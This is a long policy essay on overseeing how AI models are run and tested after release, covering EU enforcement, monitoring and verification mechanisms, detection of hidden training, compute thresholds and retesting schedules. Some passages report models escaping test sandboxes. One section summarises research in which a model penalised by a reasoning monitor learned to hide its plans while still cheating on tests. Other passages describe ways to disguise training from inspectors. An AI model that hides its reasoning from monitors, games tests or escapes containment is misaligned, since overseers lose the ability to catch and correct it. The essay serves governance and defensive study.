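As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and hadn't opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that view and the courts accept it, the same reasoning could apply to a model that spends its first months working on its successor. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission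 to state its interpretation now, because a case-by-case approach doesn't give companies legal certainty. He says the Act will have to change if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape during testing.

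## Monitoring and verifying how models are run

To enforce rules on internal use, a regulator first has to find out how a company is running its models. The same applies to rules on longer reasoning, better scaffolds and learning from users, which can all change what a model does while barely adding to its training compute. One response is to oversee inference itself. An authority would then need to know who is using a model and how heavily, whether it is the model that testers examined, and whether anyone can stop it.

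*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes twenty mechanisms for overseeing how models are run, in three groups. Monitoring produces evidence about how people use a model, verification lets others trust that evidence, and enforcement limits what the model can do. Ansari rates each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term (two to three years away), in need of research and development (five to ten years), or speculative. The paper's evidence comes from the documentation of four commercial services, run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

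| Group | Mechanisms | Currently deployable | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Classifying workloads, measuring energy per request |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Three kinds of proof about which model produced an answer |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are "currently deployable", which means only that a major company has the main component in production. Ansari finds that they are ready mainly where the company running the model cooperates.

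A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with Ansari on five. That gives a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious. Ansari counts both of those mechanisms as deployable, so under the second rater's ratings the number of deployable mechanisms would be thirteen. The kappa is a rough estimate because it is based on only seven mechanisms, and the unweighted version, which treats all disagreements alike, is 0.53.

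The gaps are mostly in verification, as I'd expect of tools that companies built for their own purposes. Companies have to bill customers and cut off abusers, but few customers ask them to prove that their records are true. Companies can also shut these tools down for business reasons. OpenAI had scheduled one of Ansari's examples of evaluation reporting, a platform it runs, to shut down on November 30, 2026.

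### Who is using how much

When a program sends a request to a commercial model, the reply includes a record of how many tokens the model read and wrote, usually with a separate count of reasoning tokens for reasoning models. All four services produce these records. A provider knows how many parameters its model has, so it can use the 2P formula to calculate compute from the token count. A job of 10 million tokens on a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a regulator could ask for a report on every job above a threshold of about that size. These reports would capture the test-time compute that training thresholds leave out.

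It is hard to decide what counts as one job. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, and that several parties may run the same agent on the same problem without knowing about each other. An agent that keeps learning also mixes inference with training. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, so it is also hard to say where the limit should be.

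Usage records are more useful when linked to the customer's identity. Compute providers, the cloud companies that rent out chips, are well placed to collect both. According to Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, for billing and fraud detection. Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, would add the customer's identity, its real owners and the purpose of the work. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 included identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies.

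The researchers Egan and Heim propose that a provider add up each customer's chip-hours and get a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. Nvidia's H100 chip can do up to 989 trillion operations a second. If a customer's software achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and the provider might set its first warning at half that. But each provider knows only about the chips it rents out. A company that used as many chip-hours to serve a popular chatbot would also set off the warning, so someone would still have to find out whether it was training anything.

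Identifying customers is harder for companies that sell a model's answers. A customer planning a large training run signs a contract and stays for months, whereas requests to a model arrive in huge numbers, often from other software. The four services all tie requests to an account, but they keep the content only for a limited time. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Google says its standard is 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. An investigator studying how an agent's behaviour had changed over six months would find most of the evidence gone.

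### Proving which model answered

A test report is useful to a customer only if the customer is using the model that was tested. At present, the customer has to take the provider's word that this is so.

The most practical alternative uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't normally look into or alter. It could work like this:

1. Testers examine a model and publish a fingerprint of it, a short number computed from the file that changes if any weight changes.
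2. When the provider loads a model, the sealed hardware computes the fingerprint of the weights and the code around them, and signs the result with its own built-in key.
3. An outsider checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

Ansari rates this as near-term. Nvidia, Google and Amazon already sell hardware or cloud services with sealed environments, but none of the four model services lets customers use them to check its answers. The obstacle is the companies' product decisions more than missing technology. A stronger method, the zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but the method is far too slow and expensive for a frontier model.

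The checks companies use in production are more limited. Anthropic and Google sign a model's reasoning so that, when it comes back later in a conversation, their servers can check that nobody has altered it. The signature protects the provider but doesn't let an outsider confirm which model wrote the text.

Fingerprints would help most by giving testers a fixed object to test. They would immediately show that a model had changed since its last test, but not whether the change mattered. A model that Cursor updates every five hours would get a new fingerprint with each update. The fingerprint would also have to cover anything the software loads alongside the released file, because *In-Cell Learning* describes a model that keeps learning while that file stays the same.

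### Limits on agents

Enforcement can work without settling any of these questions, because it acts on what a model is about to do. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file. It writes a request, and software outside the model checks it against a written policy of which tools the agent may use and on what. The software then carries out the request, refuses it or asks a person. A sandbox, an isolated computer environment, limits the damage if the policy allows something it shouldn't.

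All four services support such policies. OpenAI supplies its own sandbox, while the others mostly give customers instructions for building one. Providers can also cap how many requests a customer sends, suspend an account or withdraw a model. The July 2026 incidents, in which models got out of their test environments, show that sandboxes can fail.

These limits suit the cases that a FLOP count handles worst. When an agent improves by rewriting its scaffold, its weights stay the same, but it still needs permission to use each tool. Osogami would base regulation on this and limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of a certain length are very low-risk, regulators could allow slightly longer ones, and so on. The number of actions is easy to record and does not depend on how the model was trained. But it is a crude measure,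 since one action can read a file and another can start a program that runs for a week.

### What depends on telling training from inference

So far the provider has kept the records. An agreement between countries that don't trust each other would need evidence from outside the provider, and inspectors would first want to know whether a data center is training models or only running them.

The clearest example is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let people keep using existing AI models but restrict the training of new ones. I calculated the last column of the table, which shows how long 1,000 H100 chips would need, again at 40% of their top speed.

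| Training compute | Rule above this level | Time on 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of existing models | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all | 29 days |

A data centre with 1,000 chips could therefore serve customers legally, switch to training for a long weekend and break the second limit. Under the agreement, any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues argue that an illegally large run on fewer chips would be too slow to be practical. That is true of the 10²⁴ limit, which 16 chips would need about five years to reach, but the same chips could reach 10²³ in six months.

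The agreement depends on this distinction because controlling inference as well would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to do so once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running. They want to stop training well before that point, which is partly why they set their limit below the compute used for some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such thresholds should account for what extra inference can add.

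### What an inspector could measure

Training and inference differ physically. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference does. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also have to pause regularly, about once a second, to exchange results.

One source of evidence is the data that Nvidia's chips report about themselves every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected this data from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to recognise training, which it did with 98.2% accuracy. It detected between 43% and 87% of the most difficult disguised workloads, which were of a type it hadn't learned from. When the disguised training used several chips, it detected at least 99.6%. The multi-chip case is more important because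 large models need many chips.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms if it runs all the time. This one wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training. A chip that ran only inference would therefore get about 88 false flags a day, unless the inspector waited for several positive samples in a row before flagging it. The method also assumes that the owner can't tamper with the chip's measurements, and the secure hardware that would guarantee this isn't available yet.

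A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The moment when the program changes the weights was the easiest to recognise.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns the electrical pattern of the work an operator has declared, rather than the pattern of training, and flags everything else. The detector detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so it could be training or something else, such as a physics simulation.

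The result comes from a single chip running a small model, and it depends on how the declared work is recorded. When the recording left out the chip's idle periods, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, which makes the mistake obvious. With other faults in the recording, the detector missed every episode and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly run known training to check that the detector still works. A company that serves dozens of models would have a lot to record.

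*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training in a whole building's main power supply. An ordinary meter that takes two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise in the paper still hid 13% of runs after a full day, but in a small experiment, training an equally good model this way took 93% more compute. The power data was simulated, because the companies that own large data centres don't publish theirs. Some ordinary inference, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, has a similar rhythm.

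Power draw is a much worse guide to how much computation took place, which is what MIRI's thresholds depend on. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain that the energy needed for one operation varies with things a meter can't measure, including the chip's number format. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's maximum in the declared format. With the tightest restrictions, including rerunning the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to the 1,000 H100s in the example, the hidden work could still reach 10²³ FLOP in about 20 days. These figures are upper limits, and a real cheat might manage less.

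The other obvious thing to check is network traffic, because large training runs move a lot of data between chips. An agreement could go further and physically limit the connections between chips, so that they could run models but not train large ones together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this one of the most effective options if governments need something soon, but warns that the limits might also block permitted uses, such as models that handle images or video, and might stop working if developers change how they train.

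### Why reinforcement learning is harder to recognise

Developers have already changed how they train by using reinforcement learning, in which the chips that generate rollouts are doing inference. When Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model, 20 servers generated rollouts and eight did the training. A perfect detector would report inference on the 20 and training on the eight. If the 20 were in another country, as some of Cursor's rollout servers were, an inspector there would find no training.

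The experiments by Kimpson and colleagues and by Rahman and Tajdari didn't include rollouts. Kimpson and colleagues looked only for training in which all the chips work in step. Reinforcement learning may not show that pattern clearly, even on the chips that do the training, because those chips can spend much of their time waiting for rollouts.

MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so rollouts presumably count towards its limits. Suppose a developer gives an existing model further training that takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of it for rollouts. The agreement would prohibit this run. An inspector who could identify only the chips doing backward passes would count 9 × 10²² FLOP and allow the run.

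I don't think better sensors can solve this completely. A rollout and an answer to a customer can be the same computation. The rollout is part of training because its text is then used to train a model, and a power meter can't detect that. Proof of which model each server is running would help more, because servers that generate rollouts keep loading new weights, while an ordinary service might run the same ones for weeks. An inspector could treat frequent changes as a sign of training and ask for an explanation. This would work less well for synthetic data, which a developer can generate with a model that never changes.

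### When a monitor's verdict becomes a training signal

Developers also monitor what their models write, including the reasoning before an answer. If a coding model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the program, a second model can flag this. Ansari lists this kind of monitoring among the mechanisms already in production. Outsiders, however, depend on what each company chooses to show. As of May 2026, Anthropic could return a model's raw reasoning, while OpenAI gave only summaries. The written reasoning may also omit part of what led to the answer.

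A new problem arises if the company also trains on the traffic it monitors. If an alarm lowers a session's reward, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking the shortcut, or by taking it without writing about it. Training rewards both equally because the penalty depends only on what the monitor can detect.

An experiment at OpenAI produced this effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and lowered its reward when a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it planning to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing its plans but still cheated at a significant rate, so anyone who relied on the second model alone would have thought the training had worked. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure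 on what a model writes in its reasoning.

With live traffic, a company could create the same problem without adding any penalty, by taking the seemingly prudent step of removing flagged sessions before training. The model would then learn only from sessions the monitor had passed, including those with shortcuts it had failed to flag. Discarding data can have other side effects, as Cursor found with invalid tool calls.

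A company can keep a monitor's verdicts out of training so that the model doesn't learn to satisfy the monitor, but then it can't directly use those verdicts to fix what the monitor finds. It could instead use two monitors, one whose verdicts may influence training and another used only for measurement. If the first reported steady improvement and the second didn't, the company would know that the model was learning to satisfy the first monitor. The second monitor would also slowly become less reliable, because staff who read its results would keep adjusting the training until those results improved too. A regulator that receives monitoring figures should at least ask whether the company also used the monitor's verdicts in training.

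### Privacy, volume and private hardware

Checking inference can mean reading what millions of people have asked a chatbot about their health, work or marriages, whereas checking a training run means examining one company's project. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

The mechanisms differ greatly in how much they reveal. Token counts, chip-hours and power readings contain no conversations, which Rahman and Tajdari present as a main advantage of their method. But these measurements can't show whether a long job is being used to design a vaccine or a weapon. A person or another model has to read the text to find that out. It would make sense to measure everything and use the measurements to choose a small amount of text to read, though this would miss a short, dangerous conversation.

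High volume makes monitoring harder. If a service answers a billion requests a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces a million false alarms a day. Spending one minute on each would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. In practice other models would do most of the checking, which takes compute. A monitor that reads everything and has a tenth of the main model's parameters would add about a tenth to the cost of running the service.

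None of this applies to a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer, because no provider is there to keep records, identify the user or switch the model off. Ansari's ratings cover commercial services, and for private use the paper relies on controlling the chips instead.

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but MIRI's proposal would require monitoring any group of more than 16. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants to find the smaller groups, and hundreds of thousands of AI chips, perhaps millions,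 have no publicly known owner.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The check before release therefore matters more for a developer that publishes its weights than for a company like OpenAI, because nobody can enforce a later check once the weights are public.

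## Testing a model that keeps changing

Monitoring shows how people use a model, but testers still have to check what it can do. Its weights, token budget and tools can all change after a test, so they need to try it under a range of conditions and have a rule for when to retest it.

### Several budgets instead of one

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes three gaps in rules built around training compute and proposes a reform for each.

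| Gap | Problem | Reform | How to verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold decoupling | A model trained below the threshold reaches frontier ability through longer inference | Providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model | Signed technical specifications and logs fit for an audit |
| Evaluation staleness | Tests at one budget don't describe a model that runs at a higher one | Testers run dangerous-capability tests at the highest budget on offer | A benchmark calibrated to that budget |
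| Reasoning opacity | Auditors can't see hidden reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer | Providers log full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request | Providers disclose any reasoning that isn't written out, and training that makes written reasoning less faithful |

All three gaps can occur at once. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the compute threshold. When tested with an ordinary budget and no tools, the model scores below the level testers consider dangerous. In use, it can run code and search the web, so it maps a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly published vulnerabilities.

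The poster's real example, DeepSeek-R1, is weaker. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models reason at length before answering, so longer inference doesn't explain how R1 matched o1, though efficient training might.

The abstract of *The Inference Gap* also says existing frameworks don't address these gaps, which is too strong for the EU. Under the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers should consider the computing resources available at inference time. They should also give outside evaluators free access to a model's chain of thought, where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. The code has no declared maximum budget that testers must match, but adding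 one would be a modest change. Caparelli Piochi suggests making all three reforms through technical annexes to the code.

But a limit per call would miss most of what an agent does. According to the poster, one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. If an agent makes 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each, it uses 30 million tokens, and a test of one call at the declared maximum covers 1/300 of that. Providers would need to declare a budget per task or per account. For open-weight models, nobody can enforce a budget, and Caparelli Piochi would accept a statement in the model's documentation instead.

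Evaluators already vary the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of these tasks as failures. On two simulated networks built for longer attacks, AISI reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to achieve these gains.

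When AISI estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, it deliberately caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, although both choices understate what the model can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that the estimate can't be calculated. A low, fixed token budget is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

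No test can cover every token budget, because each further gain takes many more tokens and makes accurate testing more expensive, as AISI points out. Testers can choose a budget based on the length of the task. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's work, writes that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a human expert would take. A test of week-long attacks therefore needs a far larger budget than a test of one-hour puzzles.

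Developers have also fallen short on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had run some tests without basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability.

### When to test again

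A trigger based on added compute is the easiest to administer, but it works badly for small, frequent updates. The hypothetical company from the section on live traffic, whose model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, adds 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP with each update. If the rule required a new test after a 10% increase, the company could release 312 versions before it had to test again. A new scaffold, a longer reasoning budget or a badly chosen reward would not trigger a test either.

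Testing on a fixed schedule eventually catches all of these, but the interval is hard to choose. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late because its staff were still improving their methods for eliciting the model's capabilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. A model updated five times a day would go through about 900 versions in that time.

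Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about, but using it to decide whether a model needs testing already requires a test. The usual solution is to let a lighter test trigger a more thorough one. Under the EU code, companies run lighter evaluations, which can be fully automated, at points they choose. They can define these points by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development, or the tools and access a model has. Depending on the results, a company then widens its tests or repeats the full risk assessment.

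Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, not with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as those from automated AI research.

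When a new model is compared with those already analysed instead of with last week's version, small gains add up. But the policy doesn't define "significantly", and the 30 days start only when the company reaches its own conclusion. Anthropic has also struggled to measure how far a model is from a danger level. An earlier policy called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold scale-up, but the company later said its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence.

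A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for instance by refusing less often, so oversight needs a trigger based on behavioural drift. The EU code includes one. Under the code, a material change in a model's "propensities" can require an updated report, as can a change in its capabilities or tools, a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. The company must also list in advance the conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. For example, it could list a rise of 2 percentage points, compared with the original tests, in the share of harmful requests the model answers.

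The deadline under the code depends on whether the company meant to make the change. If a deliberate change undermines the safety case, the company must finish the full assessment before putting the change on the market. For anything else, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Cursor's releases are clearly deliberate. A model that rewrites its own weights during use is a harder case, because the company chose to let it learn but didn't choose what it learned. If those changes don't count as deliberate, the looser deadline would apply to the kind of model that changes fastest.

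A model can also take a lighter route if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. This route suits small updates well if the company keeps comparing them with the same fully tested model.

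### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators can instead approve a set of future changes along with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and requires a new submission for significant changes. Since 2022, US law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

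FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough to verify
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

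In the protocol described in the 2024 text, the manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and inform users. It must keep test data away from the people and programs doing the training. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

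*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The makers retrained the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The makers tested it on a locked set of patients who didn't appear in the training data, and checked that it did no worse than the earlier version for particular groups of patients.

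A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind or support for a new make of scanner. It can't cover a new intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for would be too hard to judge in advance. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, adds that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning or for swapping in any other model. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally can't sell the device legally, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

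Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently selected devices differently.

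Continuous learning is rarer still, if it exists at all. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. But *AEGIS*, a paper on medical AI that adapts after approval, describes the devices on the market as generally locked. It also points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

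General-purpose models would be new to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, none of which appeared to use generative AI as of June.

Several features of a change plan would still suit a chatbot or coding agent. A developer could name the kinds of update it expects to make, fix the pass marks before seeing any results, keep the test questions secret from the training team and promise not to release a version that fails. The EU already has something similar for high-risk AI systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it defined at the first one, though the Act doesn't say how detailed those definitions must be.

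An FDA plan keeps a device within its intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Tests of medical devices also look mainly for a decline in performance. Fibresolve's makers had to show that the new version was at least as good as the old one, and they didn't need to check whether it had become too good at reading scans. A coding model that gets better at finding bugs may also get better at exploiting them, so its plan would need upper limits on some abilities as well as lower limits on others. The FDA can also refuse to authorise a device, but neither the EU nor California approves general-purpose models before release, so a developer's plan would have no regulator to authorise it.

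### Drift limits, logs and checks inside the model

Approval in advance works only if somebody notices when a model leaves the approved range. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several ways to keep track, some much closer to use than others, and says that none is fully developed.

The EU code already requires a changelog with every updated model report. A useful log would record the data and rewards used in each update, a fingerprint of the new weights, and the test results. It would help investigators find the version where a problem began, but they might not find the cause, because a single update could draw on billions of tokens of user traffic.

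A drift limit requires a new evaluation once a model differs too much from the version that testers examined, so it depends on a way to measure the difference. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute but is a weak indicator of safety. Developers can already compare the two versions' answers instead, but only on the questions they thought to ask. There is no established theory of how much drift is safe.

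Another proposal is to put safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and let only the rest learn. Adapters already separate frozen weights from changing ones. But the model's answer depends on both, so a new adapter can weaken refusals that the frozen weights would otherwise produce. Safety behaviour that learning can't override remains a research goal, and the nearest available substitute is a frozen filter outside the model that checks its inputs and outputs.

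Checks on a model's internal mechanisms are the least mature. If researchers knew, for example, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, software could check after every batch of updates that those features were still there. That would be faster than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers can't reliably track a feature through a long series of updates. A feature could also survive while the rest of the model stopped responding to it.

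The EU code also bars companies from training on outside evaluators' test sessions without the evaluators' permission, which addresses part of the risk that a model learns from its testers. A company that trains on live traffic would have to label those sessions and remove them from its training data.

### Five updates a day and a two-day test

Suppose a company updates its model five times a day, or every 4.8 hours, and its full test suite takes 48 hours. The suite includes agent tasks of up to 100 million tokens and sessions in which experts try to get past the safeguards. Using more chips doesn't shorten the testing much, because an agent has to take its steps in order and the experts need time.

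The company could hold back every version until it passes, with ten copies of the suite running at once. Computation wouldn't be the main obstacle. On a model with 32 billion active parameters, a hundred agent tasks of 100 million tokens take about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, two-thirds of what the hypothetical company uses for one update. But each release would come two days late, and the company would be training on reactions to a version about ten updates old. To keep its pace, it has to divide the tests:

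| When | Tests | What they can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before every update, in about an hour | 2,000 harmful requests, short question sets on weapons and hacking, brief agent tasks, ordinary quality checks | Broken behaviour, weaker refusals, large jumps in knowledge |
| On every tenth version, starting at its release | The full suite, at several token budgets and with safeguards removed | Abilities that need long runs, weaknesses that only experts find |
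| Continuously | Monitoring of live use, incident reports | Problems that the tests didn't cover |

The short tests should compare each version with the one that originally passed the full suite. Suppose the original version wrongly answers 2% of the harmful requests. With 2,000 requests, chance alone typically makes two equally safe versions differ by about 0.4 percentage points, so an update that adds 0.1 points looks like noise. After 20 such updates, or four days, the rate has reached 4%, and a comparison with the original shows the change clearly.

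The company also needs to plan for false alarms. If the short tests consist of 40 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of failing a sound model, about a third of all updates will fail at least one. Repeating a failed check with new questions, and blocking the update only if it fails twice, cuts this to one false alarm in about 250 updates. It also lets more real problems through, since a check that detects a given fault 80% of the time will block it only 64% of the time. When an update does fail twice, the company should hold it until the full suite is done, which the EU code would also require if the change undermined the safety case.

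Suppose an update makes the model much better at long cyberattacks and the short tests miss it, as they probably would if the skill appears only above 10 million tokens. In the worst case, this happens in the first version after a sampled one. The company starts the next full suite nine updates later and gets the result two days after that, when users have had the new ability for 91 hours, across 19 versions. The average delay is about 70 hours. Testing more versions would shorten the delay, but even running the full suite on every version at release would leave a delay of 48 hours.

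The company can reduce this risk by limiting what an untested version may do. New versions could handle short requests, while long agent jobs could go to the latest version that has passed the full suite. That version would be two to four days old. The limit would have to apply to each customer's total use, since someone could split a long attack into short requests.

A new version could still give a dangerous answer to a single short question that isn't among the 2,000, or respond to a trigger phrase that somebody planted in the training traffic. If the full suite later finds the fault, the company can go back to the last version that passed and lose four days of learning, but it can't undo what the model told people or did in the meantime.

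## What could replace training compute as the trigger for oversight

A testing schedule helps only if a company has to follow one. Under current law, that depends mainly on training compute, and some frontier models have already been trained with less compute than California's threshold. Legislators could use something else to decide whom to oversee and when: a lower threshold for reasoning models, inference compute, measured capability, the developer itself, the calendar, or a company's internal use of its models. A good trigger would be easy to measure, known in advance and hard to game. It would also cover the right companies and keep working as AI changes.

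### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests one way to keep compute thresholds. The rules would cover every model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, whose post-training lets it benefit from a lot of inference. He admits that this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

The compute figure is as easy to measure as before, but the condition about post-training is vague. A regulator could ask whether the developer used reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, but that question alone would miss some reasoning models, since Olmo 3 learned to reason partly by imitating text from other companies' models. The regulator could instead compare the model's scores at a small and a large token budget, but then it has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies. A second company can also add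 the reasoning later with far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold at which the EU would consider it a provider.

Most leading models now reason at length, so the extra condition would exclude few of them, and the rule would be close to lowering the threshold for everyone. By Ord's rule of thumb, even a threshold a hundred times lower would offset only about 720 times more inference. Someone who ran a model trained with just under 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 times more inference would still avoid the threshold, if the model could use that much.

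### Counting inference

A trigger based on inference compute would directly address longer reasoning. Inference compute is easy to measure because providers already record token counts. But as Ord explained, the total depends on how people use a model, which nobody knows in advance.

A yearly total of inference compute would mostly measure how heavily a model is used. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, answering a billion questions a day, uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP daily and would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 50 days, even if every question were harmless. Someone who gives a 30-billion-parameter model 10 million tokens to plan one attack uses 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is too little to notice in any total.

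A limit per task fits the second case better, but the same amount of inference adds more ability on some tasks than on others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning and on tasks that take people a long time. Ten million tokens may make a model much better at finding software flaws but hardly better at judging a poem. Inference is also easier than training to spread over several sites. An agent's owner might buy answers from two model companies and run a third model on rented chips, so that no supplier would see the whole job.

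Another option is to base the trigger on computing capacity, regardless of how it is used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that the revoked US executive order included such a trigger, which covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to do 10²⁵ operations in three days at 40% of top speed. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to tell training from inference, and a regulator knows about a building of that size long before it opens. But the rule identifies the owner of the chips, who may only be renting them out, and it misses an attacker who runs a single long job.

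### Measured capability

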